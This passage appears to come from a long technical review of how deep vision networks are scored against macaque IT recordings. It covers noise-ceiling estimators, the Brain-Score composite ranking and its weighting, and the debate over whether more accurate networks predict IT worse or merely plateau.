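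The mistake multiplies the explained variance by one over the reliability, which doubles it at a reliability of 0.50 but adds only 11 percent at 0.90. It doesn't change the ranking of networks within a single dataset, because every score is too high by the same factor. It does distort comparisons between datasets or brain areas, because it inflates scores more for noisier recordings.

### The published ceiling for IT

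In their 2018 paper, Schrimpf and colleagues reported a best IT score of 0.606, from a network called DenseNet-169, and a ceiling of 0.817. They compared the two directly and concluded that no network had yet captured everything that is predictable in IT. How much was missing depends on what 0.817 means:

| Meaning of 0.817 | Maximum correlation | Calculation | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
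| Maximum correlation | 0.817 | (0.606/0.817)² | about 55% |
| Reliability | √0.817 = 0.904 | (0.606/0.904)² | about 45% |

Neither percentage appears in the paper, but both can be calculated from its two published figures. Which one is right depends on whether 0.817 is a reliability or the square root of one. Schrimpf and colleagues split the repeats in half, correlated the halves across images for each site and applied the Spearman-Brown correction. They mention no square root here, although they did divide by the square root of a reliability for their behavioral benchmark. The 0.817 is therefore a reliability, and the best network explained about 45 percent of the repeatable variance. This percentage is approximate because both published figures summarize 168 sites, and a ratio of summaries is not the same as a summary of the ratios at each site.

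The Brain-Score software treats the IT ceiling as a maximum correlation. Its *Benchmarks* documentation defines the ceiling as the score expected of the best possible model, so a model scoring 0.8 against a ceiling of 0.8 should receive 1. The sample run in the installation guide has a raw correlation of 0.2255 on the public IT benchmark, a ceiling of 0.8158 and a final score of 0.0764, which equals (0.2255/0.8158)². Treating 0.8158 as a reliability would have given 0.2255²/0.8158 = 0.0623. The reported score is therefore about 23 percent too high as a measure of explained variance.

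The reliability also indicates how noisy single responses are. If a site has a reliability of 0.817 after 50 repeats, and the noise is independent between repeats, its noise variance on a single repeat is about 11 times its signal variance. If each picture were shown only once, a perfect model of that site would have a correlation of 0.29 with the site's responses.

### Other estimators and their errors

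The split-half method is one of several ways to correct for noise. *The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model* (Pospisil and Bair, 2021) noted that researchers had proposed many such corrections without agreeing on which was the least biased. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) has since compared five of them.

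Their mathematical model treats a site's repeatable response as a weighted mixture of underlying signals, rather than one fixed signal, and allows the weights to change from one repeat to the next. If the weights stay the same, it reduces to the model above. The weights can change because the repeats come from different people, an electrode moved between sessions, or a picture became familiar.

Two of the methods estimate the ceiling for averaged responses. One is the split-half method, with the Spearman-Brown correction and the square root. The other, which Maier and colleagues call the across-trial variance method, measures noise as the variance of responses to the same picture. It divides this variance by the number of repeats, *n*, and subtracts the result from the variance of the averaged responses to estimate the signal variance. In the example with four repeats, the averaged responses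 have a variance of 2 and single responses have a noise variance of 4. The estimated signal variance is 2 − 4/4 = 1, and the ceiling is √(1/2) = 0.71, as before.

The other three aim at the ceiling for predicting a single repeat, which matters mainly when each "repeat" is a different person hearing a story or watching a film:

| Estimator | What it correlates or fits | If the weights stay the same | If the weights change |
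|---|---|---|---|
| Split-half | Averages of two halves, then corrects for length | Accurate for an even number of equally noisy repeats | Too low, by an amount that shrinks as 1/*n* |
| Across-trial variance | Compares the variance of the averages with the noise variance | Accurate | Too low, by an amount that shrinks as 1/*n* |
| Leave-one-out correlation | One repeat with the average of the others | Approaches the ceiling from below | Too low, even with many repeats |
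| Trial-to-mean correlation | One repeat with the average of all, including itself | Usually approaches the ceiling from above | Too low once there are enough repeats |
| Leave-one-out prediction | A linear model that predicts one repeat from all the others | A lower bound | Can reach the ceiling in theory, but usually too low in practice |

An extreme case shows why changing weights lead to underestimates of the ceiling. Suppose a site has no noise but responds one way on Monday and another on Tuesday. Its average over the two days is completely repeatable under those conditions, so the true ceiling is 1. But Monday's responses correlate imperfectly with Tuesday's, and the split-half method counts the difference as noise.

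Leave-one-out prediction avoids this problem in principle, because a fitted model can recombine the signals found in the other repeats. In practice, the fitted model has so many weights that it often predicts new data poorly. Researchers also usually extrapolate its results to an infinite number of people with a curve that levels off too soon. Maier and colleagues suggest that these two errors may explain why studies often report models that score above a ceiling estimated this way.

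Some errors raise the ceiling. The two estimators for averaged responses are too high on average when the signal is weak and there are few pictures. Chance can make an estimated signal variance negative, and researchers usually replace negative values with zero, which shrinks the largest underestimates but leaves the overestimates unchanged. Noise correlated between repeats, such as a slow drift in the equipment, raises all five estimates because it looks like signal.

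Maier and colleagues checked their formulas on simulated recordings, for which they knew the true ceiling, and on three sets of human data. In the first, a person saw 100 images 12 times each in a brain scanner (fMRI). In the second, a person saw 200 images 80 times each while electrodes on the scalp recorded brain waves (EEG). In the third, 16 people watched a 48-minute television episode in a scanner. The real data followed the curves the formulas predict, but the size of the errors cannot be determined from these data, because many different true ceilings would produce the same curves.

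For averaged responses, they recommend the across-trial variance method, and advise treating its result as a lower bound if the weights may have changed. For single repeats under constant conditions, they would use the leave-one-out correlation as a lower bound and the trial-to-mean correlation as an upper bound. If the repeats come from different people, they recommend the highest of the leave-one-out estimates, chosen on separate validation data so that the choice does not inflate the result. They list omitting the square root as a common error, and advise averaging the corrected reliabilities over many random splits before taking the root.

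When only a lower bound is available, Maier and colleagues propose reporting an interval, from the uncorrected score to the score divided by the bound. For the 2018 IT result, the interval would run from 0.61 to 0.67 (0.606/0.904), or from 37 to 45 percent explained variance.

They did not test recordings from electrodes inside the brain, so the size of these errors in IT is unknown. According to the formulas, the underestimate shrinks in proportion to the number of repeats, so it should be small for the Majaj data, which has about 50, unless the sites changed a great deal between sessions. It could matter more for the *Triple-N dataset*, which has far fewer repeats.

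### Repeatability or agreement between animals

All the ceilings for IT so far measure how consistently a site responds across repeated trials. Another way to set a ceiling is to measure how well one animal's neural responses predict another's. *How to estimate noise ceilings for computational models of visual cortex* (Chen and Bonner, 2024) describes reliability across trials and reliability across subjects as the two traditional approaches.

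A ceiling based on repeatability can differ widely from one based on agreement between animals. For example, a neuron in one monkey might respond to a certain curved shape on every repeat, while no other monkey has a neuron or a combination of neurons that does the same. Because the response is perfectly repeatable, it counts in full toward the first ceiling, but it counts for nothing toward the second.

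Schrimpf and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that it may be unreasonable to expect one model to predict the neurons of every individual monkey, and that a ceiling reflecting an average monkey could be lower than their IT ceiling. They could not estimate such a ceiling because experiments of this kind typically involve only two animals. Maier and colleagues count everything repeatable as signal because encoding models normally aim to predict the recorded responses. But they also note that if the aim is to judge whether a model is brain-like, only the signals that most brains share should count, and the ceiling would be lower.

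Studies of people can include more brains. Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues (2021), in *Computational models of category-selective brain regions*, calculated both kinds of ceiling from fMRI data. For predictions within one person, they split 20 scanning runs into random halves and applied the Spearman-Brown correction. For predictions across people, they correlated each person's responses with the pooled responses of all the others, and also compared people in pairs. According to *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025), agreement between brains is typically lower than the ceiling calculated from repeated measurements of one participant, and papers often report this agreement only in their supplementary material.

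Part of that gap comes from noise. When one brain predicts another, both sets of recordings are noisy, and the maximum correlation becomes

√(reliability of the target × reliability of the prediction)

*A task-general connectivity model reveals variation in convergence of cortical inputs* uses activity in the human cortex to predict activity in the cerebellum. It calculates the highest possible correlation as the square root of the product of two reliabilities, that of the prediction and that of the measurement. By this formula, a noise-free network could correlate with an IT site of reliability 0.82 at up to 0.91. If the prediction comes from another monkey's neurons and has a reliability of 0.60, the limit falls to 0.70, even if the two monkeys represent the pictures identically. Electrodes also sample only a tiny fraction of IT, so they may miss the neurons in the other monkey that would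 have predicted the site best.

A network can predict responses at a monkey's IT sites better than another monkey's recordings can simply because the network's features are noise-free and far more numerous. To use agreement between animals as the standard networks must meet, researchers would have to correct for noise in both animals, give the network and the second monkey a similar number of predictors, and fit both with the same kind of mapping.

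## How Brain-Score turns predictions into a ranking

Brain-Score combines a network's results on many datasets into one number and ranks networks by it. Its basic unit is the benchmark, which Schrimpf and colleagues defined in 2018 as a metric applied to a set of experimental data. For example, one benchmark applies the median correlation on held-out pictures to the Majaj recordings from IT. Applying a different metric to the same recordings makes a second benchmark. In March 2026 the platform accepted one of these from a contributor (S4b1n3, 2026, *Add ReversePredictivity (muzellec2026) benchmark*). It uses the Majaj responses to predict a network's features instead of the other way round.

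A benchmark also includes instructions for repeating the experiment on a network. The software treats the network like a laboratory animal, according to Brain-Score's *BrainModel interface*. It starts a "recording" in IT from 70 to 170 milliseconds, presents the pictures and collects a table of activations. For a behavioral benchmark, it starts a task, such as naming the object in a picture or picking the odd one out of three. Each network also has a specified input size in degrees of the visual field, because the same picture can fill a monkey's central vision or only a corner of it.

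### The three scores of 2018

The first Brain-Score was the mean of three results: neural predictivity for 88 sites in V4, neural predictivity for the 168 sites in IT, and a measure of whether the network finds the same pictures difficult as people do. For DenseNet-169, the winner, the calculation was

(0.663 + 0.606 + 0.378) / 3 = 0.549

The third number takes the most work. Schrimpf and colleagues used the answers of 1,472 people who had seen pictures online for 100 milliseconds each. After each picture, the person chose between two objects, the one in the picture and one of 23 others. The benchmark covers 240 pictures, ten for each of 24 objects, so there are 240 × 23 = 5,520 combinations of a picture and a wrong answer. The network goes through the same test as follows:

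1. A classifier learns to name the 24 objects from the features of the network's last layer before the output. It trains on 2,160 other pictures and then gives each of the 240 test pictures a probability for every object.
2. For each wrong answer, the software divides the probability of the right object by the sum of the two. If a picture of a dog gets 0.6 for "dog" and 0.2 for "bear", the network's hit rate against "bear" is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.
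3. It converts the hit rate to d′, which is Z(hit rate) − Z(false alarm rate), where Z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The false alarm rate is how often the network picks "dog" for pictures of other things. If that is 0.10, d′ is about 2.
4. It subtracts the average for the same pair of objects. Dogs may be harder to tell from bears than from zebras, and a network should get no credit for reproducing only that.
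5. It correlates the resulting table with the same table for people, and divides by the square root of the reliability of the human data.

A network that never made a mistake would score badly on this measure because it would have no pattern of errors to compare. Even PNASNet, the most accurate network in the study, was more than one unit of d′ worse than people on 35 percent of the combinations. It was more than one unit better on another 4 percent, which also lowered its score.

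The three scores are not on a common scale. The neural scores are correlations that are not corrected for noise. Step 5 corrects the behavioral scores for noise, which should give a perfect network a score of 1, but the same paper compares those scores with a ceiling of 0.497.

### What separated the networks

The 2018 table has 25 rows. These seven show its range:

| Place | Network | V4 | IT | Behavior | Brain-Score |
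|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DenseNet-169 | 0.663 | 0.606 | 0.378 | 0.549 |
| 2 | CORnet-S | 0.650 | 0.600 | 0.382 | 0.544 |
| 3 | ResNet-101 | 0.653 | 0.585 | 0.389 | 0.542 |
| 17 | VGG-19 | 0.672 | 0.566 | 0.338 | 0.525 |
| 22 | Best BaseNet | 0.652 | 0.592 | 0.256 | 0.500 |
| 23 | AlexNet | 0.631 | 0.589 | 0.245 | 0.488 |
| 25 | SqueezeNet 1.0 | 0.641 | 0.542 | 0.180 | 0.454 |

All 25 IT scores lie between 0.542 and 0.606, a range of 0.064. The behavioral scores run from 0.180 to 0.389, a range more than three times as wide. In an average with equal weights, the component that varies most has the most influence on the order. DenseNet-169 scores 0.095 higher than SqueezeNet 1.0 overall, and about 70 percent of that difference comes from behavior, 22 percent from IT and 8 percent from V4.

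The BaseNets are small networks that the same group built as a baseline. The best of them predicts IT better than third-place ResNet-101 but ranks 22nd because of its behavioral score. If we average only V4 and IT, this BaseNet rises to 7th and ResNet-101 falls to a tie for 12th. Behavior matters less near the top. Among the first 21 networks, scores span a range of 0.068 for behavior, 0.059 for V4 and 0.047 for IT, so all three affect the order. The overall scores of these networks are so close that three of them tie at 0.541.

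Schrimpf and colleagues argued that all three benchmarks were worth keeping because they do not duplicate one another. Across the networks they tested, behavioral scores correlated with V4 scores at 0.66 and with IT scores at 0.86.

The group designed its own entry, CORnet-S, to rival the best networks on Brain-Score with far fewer layers. They developed it from the BaseNets and gave it four areas that each feed their output back into themselves. It came second. In 2020 they called it the first success of model building guided by the benchmark, and it showed that a compact network with a layout closer to the brain's could score about as well as much deeper ones. It is weaker evidence about IT, because CORnet-S leads AlexNet by 0.056 overall but only by 0.011 on IT, and more than 80 percent of its overall lead comes from behavior.

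### From three benchmarks to more than a hundred

Brain-Score began as Martin Schrimpf's doctoral project at MIT, and he and colleagues now develop it there and at EPFL in Switzerland. By 2020 it had six benchmarks in use and 23 in preparation. Some of the additions extended the same method to earlier visual areas. The public data for these areas include the responses of 102 V1 neurons and 103 V2 neurons to synthetic texture patches, according to BERG's *brainscore_vision*, the documentation of a toolkit that simulates neural responses.

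Other added benchmarks use published measurements of single neurons, such as whether a V1 neuron prefers fine or coarse stripes and how much a pattern around its receptive field suppresses it. They make the same measurements on a network's units and compare the two distributions. This needs no regression, so a network cannot score well merely because some weighted sum of its features happens to fit the neural data.

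In 2022, Brain-Score held a competition with 33 benchmarks. Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024) counted 51 metrics in *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* In June 2026, the software had more than 100 benchmarks, according to its description in *brain-score repositories* on Good First Issue, a directory of open-source projects. These totals exaggerate the number of independent tests, because one dataset can yield many benchmarks. A proposal from June 2026 would add 12 from the *Triple-N dataset* by scoring four brain areas in three ways each.

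The Majaj data are still the reference point for IT. *Add Li2026 (Triple-N) macaque NSD neural benchmark* (KartikP, 2026) proposes a much larger benchmark, with 21,059 IT units from five monkeys looking at natural scenes, compared with 168 sites from two monkeys looking at gray renderings in the Majaj benchmark. KartikP first used the time window in which each neuron responded most reliably, but changed to the Majaj benchmark's window of 70 to 170 milliseconds because the earlier choice probably inflated the scores and made them impossible to compare with those on the other IT benchmarks. The code also includes benchmarks from Papale and colleagues' recordings and from human brain scans, and *LAION-fMRI benchmark* (KartikP, 2026) proposes adding another set of scans from five people, with a region labeled IT.

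Brain-Score still ranks models by their average benchmark score. *Integrative Benchmarks* justifies this on the grounds that the best model of a domain should explain all the neural and behavioral data. But benchmarks now correct each score for the noise ceiling, so current scores cannot be compared with those in the 2018 table.

IT's share of the overall score has probably shrunk too, from one third in 2018. Ahlert and colleagues describe the overall score as the mean of a neural and a behavioral score, with the neural benchmarks grouped into V1, V2, V4 and IT. If the four areas count equally, IT makes up one eighth of the total.

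When Ahlert and colleagues examined the ranking in 2024, a convolutional vision transformer was first and a version of ResNeXt, a large convolutional network, was second. On the neural score alone they were 71st and 75th, so dozens of networks predicted the recordings better than the overall leader did.

### Private data and the choice of layer

Anyone can download the software and run the public benchmarks. To get a score on every benchmark, a researcher has to submit the network to the website, which runs it on data that Brain-Score does not release. Withholding the data makes it harder to tune a network to the test responses, but it does not prevent selective reporting. Until early 2024, Brain-Score promised in its submission template to keep results private unless the submitter agreed to publish them, so researchers could leave disappointing networks off the ranking.

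Private data also changed how a network's layers are matched to brain areas. In 2018, Schrimpf and colleagues used the best-scoring layer for each area in every network except CORnet-S. Now the software scores the layers on the public version of a benchmark, assigns one to each area, and computes the final score on the private data, as Brain-Score's *Developer Clarifications* explains. Researchers with their own theory of which layer corresponds to IT can specify that layer.

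The layer assigned to IT is fixed before the private test, though for most networks recordings still determine which layer that is. Fixing it makes the comparison consistent, because a network must use the same layer to predict every set of IT recordings.

### Why test a network on everything at once

Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2020) give the fullest defense of this design in *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence*. They argue that vision science has long followed a strategy of "divide and conquer later". One laboratory models edge detection in V1, another models texture in V2 and a third studies how people recognize faces. Each model fits its own experiment, and nobody finds out whether the models would work together. A researcher with a new idea has little reason to check, because the relevant data are scattered among laboratories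 and hard to use without detailed knowledge of each experiment.

Brain-Score collects the experiments in one place and tests every model on all of them. A model has to accept images as input, consist of neuron-like parts with a stated correspondence to brain areas, and be able to attempt the tasks that the human or animal subjects performed. It then makes a definite prediction for any experiment, including ones its designer didn't know about, and each prediction can turn out to be wrong. Neural data can distinguish between networks that give identical answers through different internal steps, which behavioral data alone cannot do.

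I agree with the central point about breadth. A regression with thousands of weights can fit one dataset for many reasons, and a network that does well on twenty unrelated datasets is harder to dismiss. This is a reason to run many tests, but it doesn't show that their results should be added together.

### Equal weights and unequal influence

Schrimpf and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that a plain mean ignores differences in scale and may penalize scores that vary little. They preferred it to averaging ranks because, with ranks, even a difference of 0.001 counts as meaningful. In 2020 they kept equal weights because any other choice seemed arbitrary to them, and said they wanted researchers to debate which benchmarks matter most.

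Ahlert and colleagues found that, with equal weights, the behavioral score accounted for 95.25 percent of the variance in the overall score across the networks on the platform, and the neural score for 33.33 percent. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because the two scores are correlated. The effect visible in the 2018 table therefore persisted after dozens of benchmarks were added.

Ahlert and colleagues tried two alternatives. The first rescales every metric to the same mean and spread before averaging. Its ranking correlated with the original at 0.92, and behavior still dominated, because a few networks with extreme neural scores widen the spread and leave the other networks' rescaled neural scores close together. A network's score would also change whenever someone submitted another network. The second alternative averages each network's ranks, and its ranking correlated with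 the original at only 0.47. That seems rather low for two rankings of the same networks from the same results, given that people use the list to name the most brain-like model, though Ahlert and colleagues call the differences arguably not dramatic.

Averaging also doesn't enforce the principle that the best model should explain all the data, since a high score on one benchmark makes up for a low score on another. Schrimpf and colleagues mention using a network's worst score instead. In the 2018 table, that would have ranked the networks by behavior alone, because behavior was every network's lowest score of the three. Using the worst score requires a common scale just as much as averaging does.

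There may be no good way to combine the metrics into a single number. Among 80 networks with complete results, the average correlation between pairs of metrics was only 0.198. Ahlert and colleagues conclude that, if the metrics are sound, similarity to human perception has several dimensions. Brain-Score also publishes separate results for each area, which are the ones to use for a claim about IT.

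### Two monkeys and gray pictures

The original neural scores also rested on little biological data, since both came from the same two monkeys and the same 2,560 synthetic images. A network could score a few thousandths higher by fitting those animals or that style of image. Schrimpf and colleagues listed this among the limits of the first version and asked for more animals, photographs, distorted images and artistic renderings. The newer benchmarks address that request, but the old data still count toward the average, with less weight.

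They also warned that the composite score mixed species, since it combined recordings from macaques with behavior from people. They wrote that no single model should ultimately fit both, and they planned separate scores for each. By 2020 their emphasis had changed. They described the human and macaque ventral streams as nearly identical and expected models to need only slightly different anatomical assignments for each species.

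*Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT*, by Fide, Muzellec and colleagues, raises another limitation, which more pictures would not fix. Brain-Score and similar benchmarks rely mainly on responses from subjects who looked at pictures passively, and IT may respond differently when an animal has to use what it sees.

### Competing for a score or testing an idea

A public ranking encourages people to seek higher scores. Someone can change a network's training and submit the result if the score rises, without any hypothesis about the cortex. Schrimpf and colleagues recognized in 2018 that Brain-Score shows which of two models is better but not why, and added in 2020 that it does not show what to change next.

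They answered in 2020 that the network is itself the hypothesis, and that accurate models can come before understanding. They cite Kepler, whose laws of planetary motion preceded Newton's explanation by decades. The comparison is too favorable to the networks, since Kepler's laws were a few short statements that a theorist could try to derive, while a network has millions of weights. Their practical argument is stronger. Physiologists have already used such models to design images that drive chosen neurons in a monkey's visual system, which works whether or not anyone understands the model.

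To prevent overfitting, they proposed limiting how often a researcher can see test scores, estimating how well results carry over to new data, and continually adding benchmarks. If a model eventually fitted all the benchmarks and also passed the newest ones, they would accept that it had "overfit" the whole domain and consider that a success.

That reply holds only if each benchmark measures the ability it is named after. In August 2026, Dujmović and colleagues presented a conference paper on one of Brain-Score's benchmarks for Gestalt perception, the tendency to see separate elements as a whole. According to the paper's title, networks that score well on the benchmark do not process Gestalts as people do.

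## Whether accuracy, scale and neural training improve prediction of IT

Most of the networks that Brain-Score ranks learned to classify photographs without any neural data. Researchers first attributed these networks' success in predicting IT to accuracy, reasoning that a network that recognizes objects as well as a monkey does may have to compute something close to what IT computes. If so, every advance in computer vision would also produce a better model for neuroscience. Evidence from 2014 supported this view, but evidence from 2018 weakened it. Researchers now disagree about whether the most accurate networks predict IT worse than older ones or just no better.

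### The correlation of 2014

Yamins and colleagues tested whether more accurate networks predict IT better, using thousands of small convolutional networks and the Majaj data, which cover 5,760 pictures and 168 IT sites. For each network, they measured how accurately a linear classifier could categorize the pictures from the output layer, and how much variance the same layer explained at the median IT site.

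The networks differed in 57 settings, such as the number of layers (one to three), the activation threshold and the size of the receptive fields. Their filter weights were random, so a network's accuracy depended on its settings and not on training with labeled photographs. The group drew 2,016 networks at random, found 2,043 more by searching for settings that gave high accuracy, and another 1,876 by searching for settings that predicted IT well.

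Accuracy and IT prediction correlated at 0.55 among the random networks and at 0.78 among those from the search for accuracy, although that search used no neural data. Part of the increase may be statistical, because the search added very accurate networks that random draws seldom produce, and a wider range of accuracy tends to raise a correlation. Two other results are harder to explain this way. None of the 57 settings correlated with IT prediction nearly as strongly as accuracy did. The best networks from the search for accuracy also predicted IT as well as the networks selected for predicting IT, while selecting for IT prediction did not produce equally accurate networks.

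The group then searched for a much more accurate network by combining several small ones, using a separate set of pictures with different objects, categories and backgrounds. The resulting four-layer network was as accurate as classifiers that used responses from the IT sites. Its top layer predicted 48.5 percent of the explainable variance at the median IT site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. Its third layer was the best match for V4, where it predicted 51.7 percent.

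Many IT sites respond to categories. If a site fires for faces and little else, any system that can recognize faces will predict it fairly well, even if the system works differently from IT. Yamins and colleagues therefore tested an imaginary model with perfect knowledge of every picture's category label. It predicted IT better than chance but significantly worse than their network did. An IT site responds differently to different chairs and poses, and labels can't predict those differences because every picture of a chair has the same label. High accuracy is therefore not enough to predict IT well. If a network became more accurate by discarding every difference within a category, it would resemble the imaginary model and predict IT less well than before.

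Prediction has improved slowly on these recordings. The best network in the 2018 Brain-Score table explained about 45 percent of the repeatable variance at the same sites, compared with 48.5 percent four years earlier. The two figures come from different fitting procedures and different numbers of pictures, so they do not show a decline, but they also show no obvious gain, despite rapid progress in computer vision over those years.

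### The break at 70 percent

By 2018, researchers usually measured a network's accuracy as the percentage of ImageNet photographs for which its top-ranked category matched the label. AlexNet scored 57.7 percent, and PNASNet, the most accurate network that Schrimpf and colleagues tested, scored 82.9 percent. Across all their networks, including many small, randomly assembled ones, ImageNet accuracy correlated with Brain-Score at 0.92. Among networks with at least 70 percent accuracy, the correlation was not statistically significant.

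Both results concern the composite Brain-Score, which also includes V4 and behavior. Later papers sometimes wrongly cite the 0.92 as a correlation with the prediction of IT. Schrimpf and colleagues call the correlation between accuracy and neural prediction "weak" among recent networks. They add that some of these networks predict neural responses better than others, but not because they are more accurate. For example, AlexNet scored 0.589 on IT in their table and ResNet-101 scored 0.585, although ResNet-101 is at least 12 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet.

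The correlation among networks above 70 percent accuracy was not significant, but it may still be above zero. These networks covered a narrow range of accuracy, and their Brain-Scores lay roughly between 0.52 and 0.56, so a modest relationship would have been hard to detect. The 2018 data show that accuracy had stopped being a useful guide for choosing among the best networks, but not that further gains in accuracy were harmful.

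### Evidence of a decline

Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) made the stronger claim in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*. They first took the scores published on the Brain-Score website for 104 networks on three sets of IT recordings. In each set, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy predicted IT less well.

They then checked this with a different kind of recording, taken from 95 sites in the face patches of two monkeys. Face patches are parts of IT that respond strongly to faces. Each monkey saw only 14 pictures, but these were high-resolution color photographs, much closer to ImageNet than the gray renderings of the Majaj data. The monkeys fixated one point of a photograph after another, so different parts of it fell on the region of the visual field to which the neurons responded. This produced a map of which parts of each photograph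 made the neurons fire.

To score a network, the group cut its feature map into patches that matched the fixation points. They fitted a partial least squares regression to the patches from all but one photograph and used it to predict the responses to the remaining photograph's patches. They divided the rank correlation between predicted and actual responses by each site's noise ceiling and reported the layer with the best result.

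Across 135 networks, the more accurate ones again tended to predict IT worse, regardless of network type. The sample included 62 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, 25 vision transformers, 23 networks trained on additional data, 10 trained without labels and 15 trained to resist noise or adversarial examples, which are pictures with tiny changes that make a network misclassify them. In the maps, IT sites responded most to faces, other objects and things that usually accompany faces, whereas the best-fitting units of the most accurate networks responded strongly to backgrounds, which may explain why those networks predicted IT worse.

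*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) extended the claim to several hundred networks from one public library. It measured accuracy on a version of ImageNet that allows several correct labels per photograph and on which five people had also been tested at length. Of the networks, 111 were as accurate as people and four were more accurate. Prediction of IT improved with accuracy up to the level of a network called TResNet, then worsened as accuracy rose further. On the Brain-Score data, the decline began at about 70 percent ImageNet accuracy, where networks explained about half of the variance.

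They also found that, below the turning point, networks with higher accuracy and more training data tended to predict IT better. Above it, none of the design choices they examined explained the differences between networks, including the number of layers, the number of parameters, the variety of the training data and the choice between convolution and transformers. This is good evidence that the usual ways of improving a vision network had stopped improving prediction. It is less clear whether they had started to make it worse, because a plateau could also produce this lack of relationship.

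### Training networks to look where people look

If accurate networks predict IT badly because they rely on the wrong parts of a picture, training them to use the right parts should improve their predictions. In 2023, Linsley and colleagues did this with a method called the neural harmonizer, which relies on a game called ClickMe. Players teach a virtual student to recognize objects by highlighting the parts of a photograph that identify them. The game produced maps of what people consider important in about 200,000 ImageNet photographs.

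During training, the harmonizer maps how much the network's decision would change if each pixel changed slightly. It compares this map with the human map at several levels of blur and adds the difference to the usual penalty for classification errors. This trains the network, without any neural data, to classify objects correctly and to base its decisions on roughly the same parts of the picture as people do.

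Linsley and colleagues trained six networks this way, including an old convolutional network (VGG16) and a recent transformer hybrid (MaxViT). In all three sets of face-patch recordings, the harmonized networks predicted responses significantly better than the best of the other networks. They also remained accurate at classifying photographs. The group concluded that training and data limit current models of IT far more than architecture does.

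The sample of six networks is small, but they differ widely in design, and comparing them with the best of 135 others is a demanding test. The choice of recordings is a greater limitation. Neurons in face patches respond strongly to faces and other distinct objects, so a network that has learned to ignore backgrounds has an obvious advantage in predicting their responses. The advantage may be smaller elsewhere in IT.

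Agreement with the human importance maps was the third measure to decline in the 2025 paper, and it dropped sharply among more accurate networks. The best match came from an adversarially trained ResNet, whose training had included adversarial examples with the correct labels. Its maps captured about half of the variance in the human maps. Linsley and colleagues argue that networks now reach high accuracy through strategies that primates do not use, such as relying on background textures or even watermarks. They recommend that vision scientists stop depending on progress in AI and instead train networks on experience that resembles an animal's, with moving scenes and changing viewpoints.

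### Scaling up under controlled conditions

Compared with older networks in a public library, a recent one may have a new architecture, more parameters, more training photographs and a different training procedure, so its score alone is not enough to tell which of these mattered. To separate these factors, Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks of their own. They used six families of architecture in many sizes, and trained them on ImageNet or on EcoSet, a collection of more than 1.5 million photographs in 565 categories that people commonly use. The training sets ranged from one photograph per category to the whole collection.

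They scored the networks on Brain-Score's public benchmarks for V1, V2, V4, IT and behavior, then fitted a curve to the relationship between scores and training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. With *C* as compute in units of 10¹³ operations, the curves are

neural alignment = 0.48 − 0.55 × *C*^(−0.16)

behavioral alignment = 1 − 1.4 × *C*^(−0.06)

Here "alignment" means the score relative to the highest possible score. As compute grows, the last term in each formula shrinks toward zero, so neural alignment approaches 0.48 and behavioral alignment approaches 1. Increasing compute from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations raises the neural curve from 0.35 to 0.42 and the behavioral curve from 0.19 to 0.39.

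According to the formula, halving the remaining gap to perfect behavioral alignment takes about 100,000 times as much compute. Halving the gap between neural alignment and its limit takes only about 76 times as much, but that limit is less than half of a perfect score. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested.

The neural limit is for all the recorded areas combined. Scale improved the models' match to IT more than to V4, V2 or V1, and it improved their match to behavior most. Adding training photographs helped more than adding parameters. According to the fitted formula, the best way to use more compute, *C*, is to increase the amount of data as *C*^0.7 and the size of the network as *C*^0.3, so ten times the compute should go toward about five times as much data and a network twice as large.

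Gokce and Schrimpf found that alignment also leveled off in networks trained without labels and in 94 ready-made networks, some of which had learned from much larger collections of photographs. The content of the pictures mattered more than their number. Networks trained on photographs of places fell below the curve for networks trained on photographs of objects, and training on 1.2 million handwritten digits had almost no effect on alignment.

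Some neural alignment does not depend on training. Untrained ResNets had a neural score well above zero, while the behavioral scores of all untrained networks were close to zero. A weighted sum of random filters can predict some of the variation in neural responses, but a network has to be trained to make the same mistakes as people. This difference may help explain why scale affects behavioral and neural scores so differently.

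### Why one group finds a decline and the other a plateau

The two groups used different networks, pictures and scores, and also summarized their results in different ways:

| | Linsley and colleagues (2023, new recordings) | Gokce and Schrimpf |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 135 ready-made ones | Over 600 trained for the study, plus 94 ready-made ones |
| IT recordings | 95 sites in face patches of two monkeys | The 168 Majaj sites in two monkeys |
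| Pictures | 14 color photographs per monkey, each seen at many positions | 2,560 gray renderings |
| Score | Rank correlation over patches of a held-out photograph | Pearson correlation over held-out pictures |
| Summary of the trend | Frontier of the best networks | Rising curve that levels off |

The recordings cannot be the whole explanation, because Linsley and colleagues also found a decline in scores from the Brain-Score website, and their 2025 analysis of those scores used the same Majaj recordings as Gokce and Schrimpf. The pictures could still affect how steep the decline is. Fourteen photographs are a small sample even if each yields many patches, because patches of the same photograph are similar.

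Ready-made networks in a public library differ from one another in more ways than the networks Gokce and Schrimpf trained. Gokce and Schrimpf varied accuracy mainly by changing network size and the amount of training data, so their sample contains many poorly trained networks and shows the early rise in detail. In a public library, accuracy also depends on new training recipes and huge collections of internet images. If those recipes lead networks to rely on backgrounds, a decline could appear among ready-made networks but not among uniformly trained ones. Gokce and Schrimpf also tested 94 ready-made networks, but they plotted the networks' scores against the number of parameters, not against accuracy.

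The methods used to summarize the data matter most, because each nearly guarantees its result. Gokce and Schrimpf fitted curves that can rise and level off but cannot fall, so the curves would level off even if the most accurate networks predicted IT slightly worse than less accurate ones.

Linsley and colleagues drew attention to the Pareto frontier, the set of networks that no other network beats on both accuracy and IT prediction. If one network on the frontier is more accurate than another, it must predict IT less well, because otherwise it would beat the other on both measures. A Pareto frontier therefore always slopes downward, even if accuracy and IT prediction are unrelated.

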